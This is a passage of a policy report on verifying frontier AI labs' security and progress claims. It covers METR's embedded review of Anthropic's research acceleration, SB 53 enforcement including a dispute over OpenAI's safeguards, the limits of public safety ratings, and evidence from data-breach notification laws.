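METR published this review on 5 November together with a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports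 that METR also saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Using an index of benchmark scores, it estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

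The scores of unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that an outsider who looked only at released models could still have made that argument.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, so it was mainly guarding against competitors rather than hackers.

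The agreement between METR and Anthropic let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's word. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

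Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in its securities filing that it had crossed the threshold. METR's work may have encouraged the announcement, but Anthropic had its own data, and securities law gave it another reason not to understate its progress to investors.

The arrangement METR used to study the pace of research could also work for security. An evaluator could spend several weeks inside a lab and then publish the security level it found for training clusters and customer servers. It could leave out the weaknesses themselves and still report whether they affected its conclusion. Anthropic objected that the RAND review reported in December 2026 lacked access to Anthropic's internal systems, an objection it could address by offering that access. One risk is that the evaluator would feel pressure to keep the lab's goodwill so that it is invited back. A legal right of access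 would reduce that pressure.

### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary promises, but since January 2026 SB 53 has required large developers to follow the protocols they publish under it. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published fuller protocols as legal deadlines approached, which is the clearest sign that such laws have affected labs.

The protocols still differed in how much security detail they included, and California's SB 53 allows both Google DeepMind's use of RAND security levels and OpenAI's list of controls. Anthropic's Risk Reports remain voluntary because the company meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Williams and Freund think these reports contain roughly what SB 53 requires labs to send the state every quarter. If so, Anthropic publishes, with redactions, information that other labs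 may share only with officials.

SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's May 2025 change to its protocol. The law lets a developer revise its protocol if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both immediately.

An early accusation under the law concerned a model's behaviour rather than the security of its weights. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own protocol required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged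 that the wording was ambiguous.

Like the dispute over insiders, the case depended on what a company had meant by its own words. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both its protocol and a safety document for the new model, and the two could be compared. A similar accusation about weight security would be harder to make, because labs don't report with each release whether access limits worked or how many copies of the weights existed.

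Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The office can investigate without announcing it, so outsiders can't conclude from a lack of public cases that the labs have complied. The state also doesn't have to explain publicly why it rejected a complaint, so an ambiguous phrase in a company's protocol can stay ambiguous unless the company rewrites it or a court interprets it.

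### What public ratings measure

Several organisations use published protocols to score companies. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades based on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well a company says it identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. In the 2025 evaluation, its researchers scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, and none scored above 35 percent.

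Raters can score a lab on whether it names the attackers it plans to stop, links security to a capability threshold, and hires outside testers. But they don't try to break into the lab, and they can't tell from a protocol whether staff follow it.

Suppose Lab A publishes a detailed plan to reach SL4, with yearly audits, but its researchers keep extra copies of the weights on ordinary servers. Lab B publishes three vague sentences and keeps its only copy in a well-guarded system. A rating based on published documents would rank Lab A higher, although its weights would be easier to steal.

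Real ratings have a similar limit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, a C+, but the reviews of December 2026 reportedly found Anthropic and OpenAI about equally secure. Both can be true because the grade also covers subjects such as governance and openness, so a customer can't learn from it whose weights are safer.

Ratings put some pressure on labs to fill gaps in their protocols. A lab can respond by improving its security or by just rewriting the protocol, which is much less work. Raters could make it harder to score well through rewriting alone by giving full marks for security only when an independent tester with access has published a conclusion.

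### Evidence from data-breach laws

The effect of disclosure on security is easier to measure in data breach notification laws, which are older. In 2003 California began requiring organisations to notify people whose personal data had been exposed, and most other states followed over the next few years. In 2011 Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti published a study of these laws, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

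The researchers used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one. Their statistical model accounted for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The estimate is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data also came from victims who chose to complain. If the laws made people more aware of identity theft, victims may have reported more of it, which would hide some of the benefit.

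The comparison with AI labs is loose. Breach laws require organisations to disclose actual failures, while SB 53 requires labs to publish plans. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell the public about stolen weights, which neither the two states nor the EU imposes. People who receive a breach notice can also protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and this may account for part of the 6.1 percent. A notice about stolen weights would not let anyone disable the stolen copy.

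There are also too few labs to detect an effect this small by counting thefts. If five labs each had a 4 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, there would be an average of 0.2 thefts a year. A 6.1 percent reduction would lower that to about 0.188, or one fewer theft every 82 years.

The study therefore gives modest support to rules that make labs disclose security failures, and very little to rules that make them publish protocols. It also suggests that the benefit would be small, since notification laws seem to have reduced the harm by only a few percent even though they affected thousands of organisations that had to answer to unhappy customers.

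### Claims that need more than a document

Comparing two documents was enough to settle some of these disputes, but it couldn't settle others, however carefully the lab had written its protocol.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the lab lowered its promise? | Dated versions of the protocol | Any reader |
| Which attackers does it leave out? | A protocol that defines its terms | Any reader |
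| Has a model crossed a threshold? | Tests of unreleased models, internal forecasts | An evaluator with access like METR's |
| Does a redaction hide something important? | The full text | A reviewer who can read it and comment publicly |
| Do the controls on copying weights work? | Access records, tests on the real systems | An inspector inside the lab |
| Could cloud staff take the weights? | Tests of the hardware, the cloud company's own records | An inspector inside both companies |
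| Has someone already stolen them? | Complete logs, perhaps secret intelligence | Possibly nobody |

Even a good inspector may be able to say only that there was no sign of theft, because a skilled intruder may have deleted the evidence or the lab may never have recorded it. Better logs would make that finding more convincing, and readers can at least check whether the lab promises in its protocol to keep them.

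Letting inspectors into Anthropic's offices wouldn't settle the question about cloud staff, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the machines. Inspectors would also need those companies' permission, or a law granting access without it.
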